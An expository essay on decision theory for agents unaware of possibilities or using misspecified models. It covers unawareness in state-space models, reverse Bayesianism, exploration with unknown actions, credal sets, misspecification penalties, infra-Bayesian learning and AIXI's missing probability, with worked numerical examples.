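*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants it. The economist Oliver Hart had made this mistake with his own house. Someone who merely thought such a regulation unlikely could ask the city, add a clause to the building contract or work out what the risk was worth to him. He would also know that he didn't know whether the regulation existed. Someone who has never thought of the regulation can do none of this, and has no probability to update by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Nobody can measure his unawareness by asking him about the regulation either, because the question would make him aware of it.

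Standard models of knowledge start from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event E is a set of states, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

- Anyone unaware of an event doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
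- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Anyone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These conflict with a usual assumption about knowledge, called necessitation, which is that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose the man is unaware of E. Then he is also unaware of being unaware of E, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E, so "he doesn't know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state. He therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which necessitation rules out. In symbols,

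U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω),

where ¬ means "not". With necessitation, the last set is empty, so the agent is never unaware of anything.

Dekel and colleagues prove that weaker assumptions also lead to an implausible result. These assumptions don't require an agent to know every proposition that is true in all states, only that any proposition it is aware of implies itself. An agent that is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

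An invented Sherlock Holmes story illustrates the problem. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at intruding dogs. One night both are silent, and Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody may have come. He doesn't know whether a man came, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of that possibility. He is unaware of it only when both animals are silent, which is also the only time nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same set of states. Watson is aware that nobody may have come. In this model he is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

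The usual way around the theorem is to stop requiring every proposition to be true or false in every state. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with separate states for the agent's own view, and in those states "the city forbids the driveway" is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a more general model for several people who may be unaware of different things. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) keeps the standard states and revises necessitation instead. Dekel and colleagues had tried an example without necessitation, but its agent was aware of some propositions without knowing that they imply themselves.

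The theorem limits how an observer can describe an unaware agent, but people can still build one, and do so by default. The theorem also allows for awareness of unawareness, a more useful state of mind in which someone knows there is an event they are unaware of. Dekel and colleagues find this quite plausible, but they find it absurd that someone could know exactly which event it is.

### Old odds after a discovery

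Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct states from an agent's actions and their possible consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to each action, so two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third action instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. Columbus discovered a new consequence of sailing west, a continent he could not have listed beforehand. Nuclear fission was a new action with familiar consequences, such as electricity and explosions.

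Bayes' rule can only remove states or shift probability among them, so it doesn't cover such discoveries. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility before and after, and that a discovery doesn't change its ranking of actions that differ only in the old states. They prove that the old probability ratios must then survive:

P_before(s) / P_before(s′) = P_after(s) / P_after(s′)

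for any two old states s and s′ that the agent considered possible. If a new action has split the old states, the ratio holds between the groups of states that replaced them.

Suppose a doctor thinks a drug has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of failing, and then learns that it can also cause an allergic reaction. If she gives the reaction 10%, the other two become 54% and 36%. If she gives it 50%, they become 30% and 20%. Both obey the rule, because it doesn't determine the new consequence's probability. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either.

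The assumption behind the rule can also be wrong, because a discovery can give information about the old possibilities as well as add a new one. If the doctor learns that the reaction strikes only patients whom the drug would otherwise have cured, all 10 percentage points should come from the 60%. That leaves 50% and 40%, which changes the ratio from 3:2 to 5:4.

### A utility for what nobody can describe

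An agent that follows this rule is surprised by every discovery and never expects another. In Karni and Vierø (2014), *Awareness of Unawareness*, the agent's list of consequences also includes x, meaning "none of the above". The paper gives the example of choosing between an established medicine and a new one that did better in tests. Each may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has imagined, so there are nine possible states, and only four of them don't involve x.

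For each action, the agent assigns a probability to x, an outcome it has not foreseen. It also gives x a single utility, u(x), which is low if it fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites it. Suppose a success is worth 100 and a failure 0. An old medicine succeeds 70% of the time and never has an unforeseen effect. A new one succeeds 80% of the time, fails 15% of the time and has an unforeseen effect 5% of the time. The old medicine is worth 70 and the new one 80 + 0.05 × u(x), so the new one is better only if u(x) is above −200.

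Karni and Vierø require that these numbers can be inferred from choices between bets that someone could settle. A bookmaker can offer a prize if neither medicine does anything unforeseen. If the patient values this bet the same as a 95% chance of the same prize, she gives the unforeseen a probability of 5%. Choices can also reveal whether she is aware of her unawareness. A patient with u(x) = −300 would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, yet she takes the old one, because the new one is worth only 65 to her. Someone who considered only success and failure would take the medicine she preferred to bet on.

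After a discovery, the probability of further unknowns may fall, stay the same or rise. Each newly charted region of the earth left less to explore, but the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions nobody had thought to ask. Karni and Vierø's theory allows for all three reactions and doesn't prescribe one.

A single u(x) is too crude, as Vierø herself later argued. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) notes that someone may expect pleasant surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and unpleasant ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. She lets the agent distinguish several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". With two actions and two known consequences, having two unknowns instead of one gives 16 states instead of nine. An outsider can check afterwards that something new happened, but not which of these unknowns the agent had expected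 it to be. A sensible agent with several unknowns may therefore look irrational to an economist who assumes there is only one.

### How a false model can escape testing

When an agent chooses repeatedly, its actions also determine what it observes. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to long horizons. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies what happens to an agent's mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, each a set of equations linking variables. It sets some variables, observes others and updates by Bayes' rule. If it observes something that all its models rule out, it abandons them and adopts a fallback set of beliefs.

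In one example, a tribe performs an elaborate ritual before every dawn because it believes its god would otherwise keep the sun from rising, though the sun would rise anyway. Under the tribe's beliefs, the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0, so nobody ever skips it. The true model and the tribe's model both predict a sunrise after the ritual, so each morning is consistent with the false belief. Skipping the ritual once would refute it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action according to the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change them.

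In another example, based on a story about colonial India, a British governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. He measures the snake population on a scale from 0 to 2. Without a bounty, he expects a population of 1 and a utility of −2. With one, he expects people to hunt the snakes down to 0, for a utility of −1. He doesn't consider that people might breed cobras to collect the money. They do, some snakes escape, the population rises to 2 and his utility falls to −5. None of his models allows for this result, so he revises his beliefs and withdraws the bounty. He was as wrong as the tribe, but he discovered his error because it led him to offer the bounty.

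In the third example, an agent never settles on one action. It repeatedly chooses left or right, and each choice actually succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other the rates are reversed. While it chooses right, each win multiplies the odds in favour of the "left is better" model by 2/3 and each loss multiplies them by 2, so a win and a loss together raise them by a third. Eventually the agent switches to left, where the odds shift back the other way, so it keeps switching forever. It always comes to expect a 75% success rate but gets 50%. A predictive check would quickly reveal the mismatch, but the agent never abandons its models because no single win or loss is impossible under either of them.

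### Putting a price on surprise

Up to this point, the agent acts as if one of its current models must be true, even if it has had to abandon others before. Halpern and colleagues therefore add two quantities. For each action a, ξ(a) is the probability the agent gives to seeing something that none of its models can explain. The other, v*, is what the agent thinks such a discovery would be worth, including its effect on later choices. The value of an action becomes

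value(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected utility now + δ × value of the best choice next time),

where both terms in the second bracket are averages over the agent's current models, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future.

Suppose the tribe chooses only once, so there is no future term. It sets ξ at 0 for the ritual and 0.1 for skipping it. The ritual is worth 9, and skipping is worth 0.1 × v* + 0.9 × 0. Skipping is the better choice only if v* is above 90, or ten times the value of the ritual.

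That is much more than the truth would be worth to them. If the ritual costs one unit of effort, a sunrise without it is worth 10. A tribe that somehow valued the discovery correctly would still get up before dawn. Repetition changes this, because a lesson learned once pays off every day afterwards. With δ = 0.99, performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.99) = 900, and sunrises without it are worth 1,000. If the tribe skips one day and expects to go back to the ritual unless something inexplicable happens, skipping pays when

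0.1 × v* + 0.9 × 0.99 × 900 > 900,

which means a v* above 981. The correct value of 1,000 is just enough. With δ = 0.9, the ritual is worth 90 and the discovery 100, but v* would have to exceed 171, so the tribe would keep the ritual. Whether awareness of unawareness frees an agent from a false model can thus depend on how much it cares about the future.

### Where the two numbers might come from

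Halpern and colleagues call v* the agent's "best guess". They include a rule for updating ξ after each observation but don't specify it. An agent that often takes an action could base ξ on an estimate of the missing mass, but different estimates can give very different values. Karni and Vierø mention a rule, anticipated by the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, that gives a new species a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) after N observations of t species. For the ecologist's 1,000 insects from 100 species, this is about 0.09%, while the Good–Turing estimate was 4%. If the tribe used these figures for ξ in the single choice, v* would have to exceed about 9,900 at 0.09% and 225 at 4%.

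Nobody in the tribe has ever skipped the ritual, so the tribe has no cases to count. It could look at how often its other untested beliefs failed when someone tested them, but it would have to decide which of those beliefs are similar to its belief about the ritual.

A further problem is that the agent that switches between left and right will never see anything that has zero probability under its models, so it could correctly set ξ to zero for both actions even though both models are false. In a noisy world, almost any observation is possible under almost any model. To be useful there, ξ would have to cover forecasts that keep failing as well as observations with zero probability.

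In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way for an agent to value a state it had never known existed. The agent learns to estimate the total reward it can collect from each state it knows about, and it gives a newly discovered state the average of those estimates as a starting value. They prove that the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on a "homeland condition", under which unknown states are, with high probability, no better than the average known one. The algorithm needs this condition because its estimates are meant to be too high rather than too low. If an unknown state were much better than average, the agent might undervalue it and never go back.

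Zhu and colleagues use the average once the agent has arrived somewhere new, not to decide whether to explore. If the tribe valued a discovery at the average of its two known outcomes, 4.5, it would never skip the ritual in the single choice, whatever the value of ξ. A large v* is no safer as a general rule, because it rewards an action for being unpredictable, and an explosion may be just as inexplicable as a breakthrough. Vierø's separate unknowns would let a designer assign different values to explosions and breakthroughs, but the agent would then need a probability for each, and, as with the catch-all's missing likelihood, someone would have to supply a number for something nobody has thought of.

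### Looking for actions nobody has thought of

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards, to agents that know only some of their available actions. The agent has a special action called "explore", which may reveal a new one. For example, a newcomer to a video game might discover that the game responds to eye movements. A humanoid robot with more than 20 joints and other moving parts has far too many possible movements for its designers to list the useful ones.

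The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the agent finds a new action on try t, given that j actions are still hidden and the earlier tries found nothing. It rises with t when someone is feeling for the power button on a new phone, because less of the surface is left to check. It may fall with t when a mathematician is looking for a proof, because each failure makes it more likely that there isn't one. It stays constant if each try is a random test.

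Suppose one action is hidden. The chance of still not having found it after t tries is

[1 − D(1,1)] × [1 − D(1,2)] × … × [1 − D(1,t)].

If D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1)², this product simplifies to (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which falls towards one half as t grows. So even an agent that explores forever has only an even chance of finding the action. The table compares this case with two others.

| Chance of success on try t | Not found after 10 tries | Not found after 300 tries | Never found |
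|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.2% | 50% |

The search with a constant 1% chance per try finds the action within 300 tries about 95% of the time. The search in the last row looks much more promising after ten tries, but its chance of having found the action hardly rises over the next 290.

Halpern and colleagues prove in general that an agent can learn to act near-optimally, whatever the hidden actions turn out to be, only if the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … grows without limit. If no single try is certain to succeed, this happens exactly when the product above shrinks to zero. In the last row the sum never exceeds 0.65, so the agent can't learn to act near-optimally in every case, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how large its reward is.

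If the sum does grow without limit, an algorithm called URMAX succeeds. It extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which assumes that anything the agent hasn't tried often enough pays the maximum reward, so that the agent has a reason to try it. URMAX works as follows:

1. Guess the number of states, the number of actions, the largest reward and how long a good policy takes to pay off.
2. Make a plan as if every insufficiently tried action, including "explore", paid the largest reward.
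3. Follow the plan. Once the agent has tried an ordinary action often enough in some state, replace the assumed results with the observed ones and plan again.
4. Once the agent has explored K₀ times in a state, set the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so that it stops.
5. If the agent finds more states, more actions or a larger reward than it guessed, abandon the plan. Otherwise, use the resulting policy for a long stretch. Either way, raise all the guesses by one and start again.

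The number K₀ is the smallest number of tries for which

D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … + D(1,K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ).

Here N is the guessed number of states, and δ is now the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, a 5% chance of failure and a constant discovery probability of 1%, K₀ is 669 tries per state. The agent never detects that its guesses have become large enough, so it keeps raising them. The long stretches in step 5 keep the later rounds of learning from lowering its average reward.

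How long this takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, the learning time is polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and actions. If it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, the time can be exponential. Halpern and colleagues suggest that designers use these results to decide whether a robot should look for new actions itself or engineers should program them.

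URMAX needs D as an input, though, and an agent can't infer D from its own failures. After 300 unsuccessful tries, the agent may be about to find the action, or the action may be practically out of reach or not exist. Whether the sum has a limit depends on tries the agent hasn't made yet. The best case is a finite and well-understood set of possibilities, such as the control settings of a helicopter, which the agent can test at random. But that agent is missing much less than Columbus was, because it can already list everything it might try and just doesn't know what works.

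Exploring is also unusually safe in this model, because it takes time or forfeits some reward but never changes the state of the world. Outside the model, testing random control settings on a helicopter could crash it, and the governor's bounty increased the number of cobras.

An agent can also learn of new possibilities from someone who already knows them. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), the agent discovers unforeseen actions and concepts partly through messages from an expert. Random exploration in earlier work of this kind added at most one new state at a time, whereas a new yes-or-no concept from the expert, such as whether there is a magnet under the table, doubles the number of states the agent can distinguish.

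## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

An agent that has no good estimate of a probability can use a range instead of inventing a single figure. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses closed, convex sets, which include their own boundary and every weighted average of their members. If there are only two possible outcomes, the set is an interval, such as a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.45.

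### Choosing by the worst case in a set

An action has a different expected utility under each distribution in the set. The usual rule, maximin expected utility, scores each action by the lowest of these and picks the action with the highest score:

value(a) = min E_p[u(a)], over all distributions p in the credal set

Suppose the die agent assumes only that the chance of a six is at least one in six on every roll, which is true with or without the magnet. A ticket that pays 60 if the next roll is a six has a lowest expected value of 10, so the agent will pay up to 10 for it. A ticket that pays 60 for any other face is worth nothing to the agent, because its assumption allows that a six is certain. The two tickets together are worth 60, since one of them always pays.

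The original agent, which gave a six a 58% chance on every roll, values the first ticket at 35 and the second at 25. A dealer who knows about the magnet can exploit this by selling it the first ticket for 30 before each fair roll, when the ticket is worth 10, and the second for 20 before each forced six, when the ticket is worthless. The agent keeps buying and loses an average of 20 per roll. The agent with the credal set refuses all of these bets. It would also refuse to buy from an honest dealer who sold the first ticket for 30 before every roll, although those tickets are worth 35 on average.

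*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the maximin rule, argues that expected utility already allows for caution. A train crash is very harmful, so engineers who maximize expected utility will take great care over the software that controls trains. This argument is good when the engineers can estimate the chance of a crash. But the die agent's mistake is in its 58% estimate, and changing its utilities would not correct that.

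### Leaving part of the world unmodelled

A credal set can fix some probabilities and leave the rest free. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. If an agent knows only this, its credal set contains every distribution that gives those zeros a probability of one. In some of these distributions the other bits are coin flips, and in others they follow a rule that no computer could calculate.

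Averaging these distributions into one would defeat the purpose, because the average makes definite predictions about the other bits. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute, since every distribution it can work with is that simple. An agent with a credal set doesn't have to assume this. A die agent that knew only that every second roll is a six could bet on those rolls and decline to bet on the others.

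The designer still has to decide which distributions to include in the set. If it contains every distribution, each action is judged only by its worst possible outcome. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing for too many kinds of error may leave little of value to say about a decision. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, argue that a designer can infer the set of distributions from several training sets, using the differences between them to judge how much the source of the data varies. The inferred set could still exclude a source unlike any of those sampled.

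### A penalty for distance from trusted models

Instead of drawing a sharp boundary, an agent can consider every distribution but take the less plausible ones less seriously. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a criterion for someone who has a set Q of trusted models and fears that none of them is correct:

V(a) = min over all p of { E_p[u(a)] + λ × min over q in Q of D(p‖q) }

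The last term is the relative entropy from p to the nearest trusted model, computed with natural logarithms. The trusted models might be climate models that a government has scientific reasons to use. The other distributions have no such support and serve only as a "protective belt" around the trusted ones. A larger λ penalizes distant distributions more heavily, so it represents more confidence in the trusted models and less fear that they are wrong.

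Nobody has to search through every p, because Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the criterion equals

V(a) = min over q in Q of −λ ln E_q[e^(−u(a)/λ)].

Suppose the only trusted model gives a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected utility is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so an ordinary agent prefers this gamble to a safe payoff of 5. With λ = 20, the value is

−20 × ln(0.99 × e^(−0.5) + 0.01 × e^5) = −20 × ln(2.085) ≈ −14.7.

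The safe payoff is worth 5 under every distribution, so it now wins. The table shows how the result depends on λ.

| λ | Chance of the loss in the distribution that gives the minimum | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 8.0 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 71% | −14.7 |
| 10 | 99.8% | −54.0 |

The agent switches to the safe payoff when λ falls below about 42. At λ = 20, it treats a loss that has a 1% probability under the trusted model as though it were more likely than not. That could be prudent or absurd, depending on how wrong the model might be. The theory doesn't specify λ, so the user has to choose it.

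If λ is infinite, the criterion becomes ordinary maximin over the trusted models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe such an agent as neutral towards misspecification, because it guards against relying on the wrong trusted model but not against all of them being wrong. Suppose the chance of the loss is 3% under a second trusted model. The gamble's lowest expected utility is then 6.7, so an agent using ordinary maximin still chooses it over the safe 5. With λ = 100, the gamble's value is 4.2, and the agent takes the safe payoff.

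Despite this fear, an agent that uses this criterion is still willing to bet on one event rather than another for the same prize if every trusted model rates the first at least as probable as the second. But λ is fixed, so the agent does not become more cautious even after a thousand failed forecasts. The criterion responds to such evidence of incompleteness only if someone adds a rule that changes λ or the trusted models.

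### Learning with sets as hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism makes credal sets part of a theory of learning. Kosoy and the mathematician Alexander Appel presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of distributions, such as "every second bit is 0", and the agent has a prior over these sets. It scores a plan by averaging the worst cases:

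value(plan) = w₁ × (lowest expected utility in set 1) + w₂ × (lowest expected utility in set 2) + …

where w₁ and w₂ are the prior weights. If each set contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. The agent can learn that a hypothesis holds even if its model omits nearly everything else about the world, so it does not need the learning problem to be realizable.

Updating is harder than it looks. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, can make an agent abandon a good plan. In Kosoy and Appel's example, someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

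- In the "copy" world, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the "reverse" world, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent plans to say "tails" if the coin shows tails. The table gives the expected reward of each plan for what to say after heads, with the contribution from the tails branch first.

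| Planned word after heads | Copy world | Reverse world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent then ignores the other branch. Saying either word now earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to follow its plan.

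Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, a scale and an offset. The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has observed. The offset is the expected reward from the branches that did not occur. Here the scale is 0.5 in both worlds, and the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Adding the offset to the scaled value of each word gives the same totals as in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

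### What infra-Bayesian learning guarantees

Theorists measure learning by regret, the difference between an agent's expected loss and the lowest expected loss that any policy could achieve. In infra-Bayesianism, both are worst-case losses under a hypothesis. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) explains results showing that, for several broad classes of hypotheses, a single policy's regret shrinks towards zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gets more time to learn. If the real environment satisfies one of these hypotheses, the agent eventually does about as well as the best guarantee possible under that hypothesis.

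Ordinary learning theory gives no comparable guarantee when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis treats observations as independent coin tosses, and action B always has a higher loss than action A. One possible policy takes B until the observations stop alternating, then takes A forever. Under each hypothesis the alternation is likely to break early, so the policy has very little regret, but if the observations actually alternate forever, it takes B forever.

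Infra-Bayesian agents can have similar faults. Suppose an agent loses 10 points each day it rains and 1 point each time it touches a hot stove. It has learned that the stove always burns, but its hypothesis allows any weather. A policy of touching the stove after every sunny day has no regret under this hypothesis. In the worst case it rains every day, so the agent never touches the stove and loses 10 points per day, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. But in a sunny climate, an agent following this policy burns its hand every day.

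More detailed hypotheses can rule out some of this behaviour without describing the world completely. Suppose it rains on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1, which is about 61% of days. The agent has no hypothesis for the whole pattern, but it has one that rules out rain on days divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other days unconstrained. Under this hypothesis, an adversary could make it rain on two thirds of days, giving the agent an average loss of 6.7. If the agent touched the stove whenever the weather had followed the full pattern, the adversary could raise that loss to 6.1 + 1 = 7.1 by producing the pattern. This policy therefore has clear regret, and an agent that learns the hypothesis cannot keep following the policy.

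The essay concludes that the guarantees are weak but better than the classical ones. An agent may need very detailed hypotheses to account for most of the good things that happen to it, and nobody has shown that a practical set of them would be enough. Hypotheses that limit the average damage from everything the agent has not modelled would help, but each needs a fixed period over which to take the average. Good and bad spells that keep getting longer would eventually violate all of them.

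In a reply to the essay, Kosoy argued that an agent might touch the stove to test whether this is sometimes useful, much as early chemists did things that looked foolish. The essayist answered that this agent had already learned that the stove burns, and that unrelated good weather should not undo the lesson. Kosoy agreed that low regret alone doesn't rule the behaviour out, though she thought natural learning algorithms would avoid it unless they had a plausible reason to touch the stove. She proposed a stricter condition, then found that it could require incompatible policies.

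The theorems also don't cover environments with traps, which are actions with permanent consequences. If one of two doors leads to lasting happiness and the other to lasting misery, no policy has low regret under both arrangements unless the agent can ask someone who knows which door is which.

### When a catastrophe is always possible

A common objection is that worst-case reasoning makes every choice look the same. If a meteor might strike at any moment, the worst case of every action is death, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

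The paper's reply is that the agent can put the meteor in a separate hypothesis with its own weight. Suppose it gives 95% to a normal world, in which two gambling machines are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and 5% to "anything could happen". The worst case of the second hypothesis is death, worth 0, whichever machine the agent plays. The machines are therefore worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The agent plays the better one, because a hypothesis under which all actions are equally bad doesn't change their ranking.

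Some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, might still have value if the meteor came. If the goodbyes are worth 0.3 in a normal world and 0.1 before a meteor, they score 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.29, so the agent keeps gambling. An agent that put both worlds in a single credal set would spend all its time on goodbyes. The reply therefore works only if the agent can give the catastrophe a weight, and a weight of 5% is as hard to justify here as it was for the catch-all hypothesis.

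Nobody has to choose a likelihood for "anything could happen", because the distributions in that set between them give any evidence every probability from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule selects whichever probability makes the agent's plan look worst. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, the update then depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. What the agent has to lose therefore partly determines how much its ignorance affects its choices after strange evidence, whereas a likelihood is supposed to measure only how well a hypothesis fits the evidence.

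### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working agent of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the extreme points of each set, because the lowest expected utility always occurs at one of them. When they gave it single distributions instead of sets, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

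In one test, the infra-Bayesian agent chose repeatedly between two machines. Each machine's chance of paying 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, this earns an average of 0.3 less per step than the first machine would have paid, while always choosing the first could earn 0.5 less than the second. The Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all combinations as equally probable would also have chosen the second machine. The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing in this test, and would have kept choosing the second machine even if the first had always paid more.

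In a second test, the agent could learn which of two machines gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The machine with the 0.7 probability also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000 in a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance of this loss per pull and 100 pulls per run. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine was which, but none to whether the world was risky.

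| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the agent with the badly wrong prior. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts on it. When most worlds were safe, caution made the infra-Bayesian agent do badly. Its median regret was 39.6, which means it chose the worse machine in 99 of 100 pulls.

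The experiment shows that worst-case choice protects an agent against bad weights, but it doesn't test what happens when a hypothesis is missing, since both agents included the risky world among their hypotheses. A moderately cautious Bayesian would probably have done well too. Once it knew which machine paid better, pulling that machine would be worth 0.7 − 10r, where r is the probability of a risky world, and pulling the other would be worth 0.3. The Bayesian would therefore avoid the trap whenever r was above 4%, leaving aside the value of what it might learn by pulling.

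Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy they tried, but they had given it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They list larger hypothesis spaces and decisions with several steps as future work.

### Missing probability in AIXI's beliefs

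A credal set can also arise without anyone designing it. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation, like those of Solomonoff's best-known mixture, may add up to less than one. Suppose the next observation can be 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. Many researchers interpret the unassigned 0.2 as the chance that the agent's interaction with the world ends, which they equate with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as total ignorance instead. The 0.2 could then belong to either observation, so the probability of a 0 is between 0.5 and 0.7.

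They calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to one. For AIXI's beliefs, the integral equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. If the smallest possible reward is zero, the ignorance and death interpretations give the same value, because the worst case under ignorance is a future without reward, which is also the result of death.

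With other rewards they can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, and no other rewards are possible. Each use of action 2 leaves half of the remaining probability unassigned. Rewards count for half in the first step, a quarter in the second and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent still gets at least 1 in every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

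Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also say that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which would discard the sign of ignorance.

The missing probability can fail to show that AIXI's model is incomplete, because it measures only how much of the mixture has stopped making predictions. A program that makes confident false predictions adds nothing to the missing probability, which can therefore be zero even when every hypothesis with much weight is wrong.

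### Outcomes outside the set

Sets of probabilities work best when an agent knows what can happen but not how probable it is. They cover the magnet well because every roll still shows one of six faces, but they don't cover King Olaf's throw of thirteen. If every distribution in a credal set gives that total a probability of zero, the set represents certainty that it won't happen.

The misspecification criterion has the same gap. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the trusted model, so the minimum is never reached at such a p. Take the earlier gamble, with λ = 20, and add a possible loss of 1,000. If the trusted model gives this loss a probability of one in a million, the gamble's value falls from −14.7 to about −724. If the model gives it zero probability, the value stays at −14.7. The agent therefore ignores any disaster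 that its model leaves out, even though it reacts extremely strongly to one that the model rates as nearly impossible.

A designer could add "something else" to the outcomes and let its probability range from 0 to 1. Unlike a Bayesian catch-all, this outcome would not need an exact probability, but the agent would still need to know how bad it could be. If it could be equally disastrous under every action, all actions would have the same worst case, unless the designer put the outcome in a separate hypothesis with a small weight. If staying at home limited the damage, the agent might always stay there.

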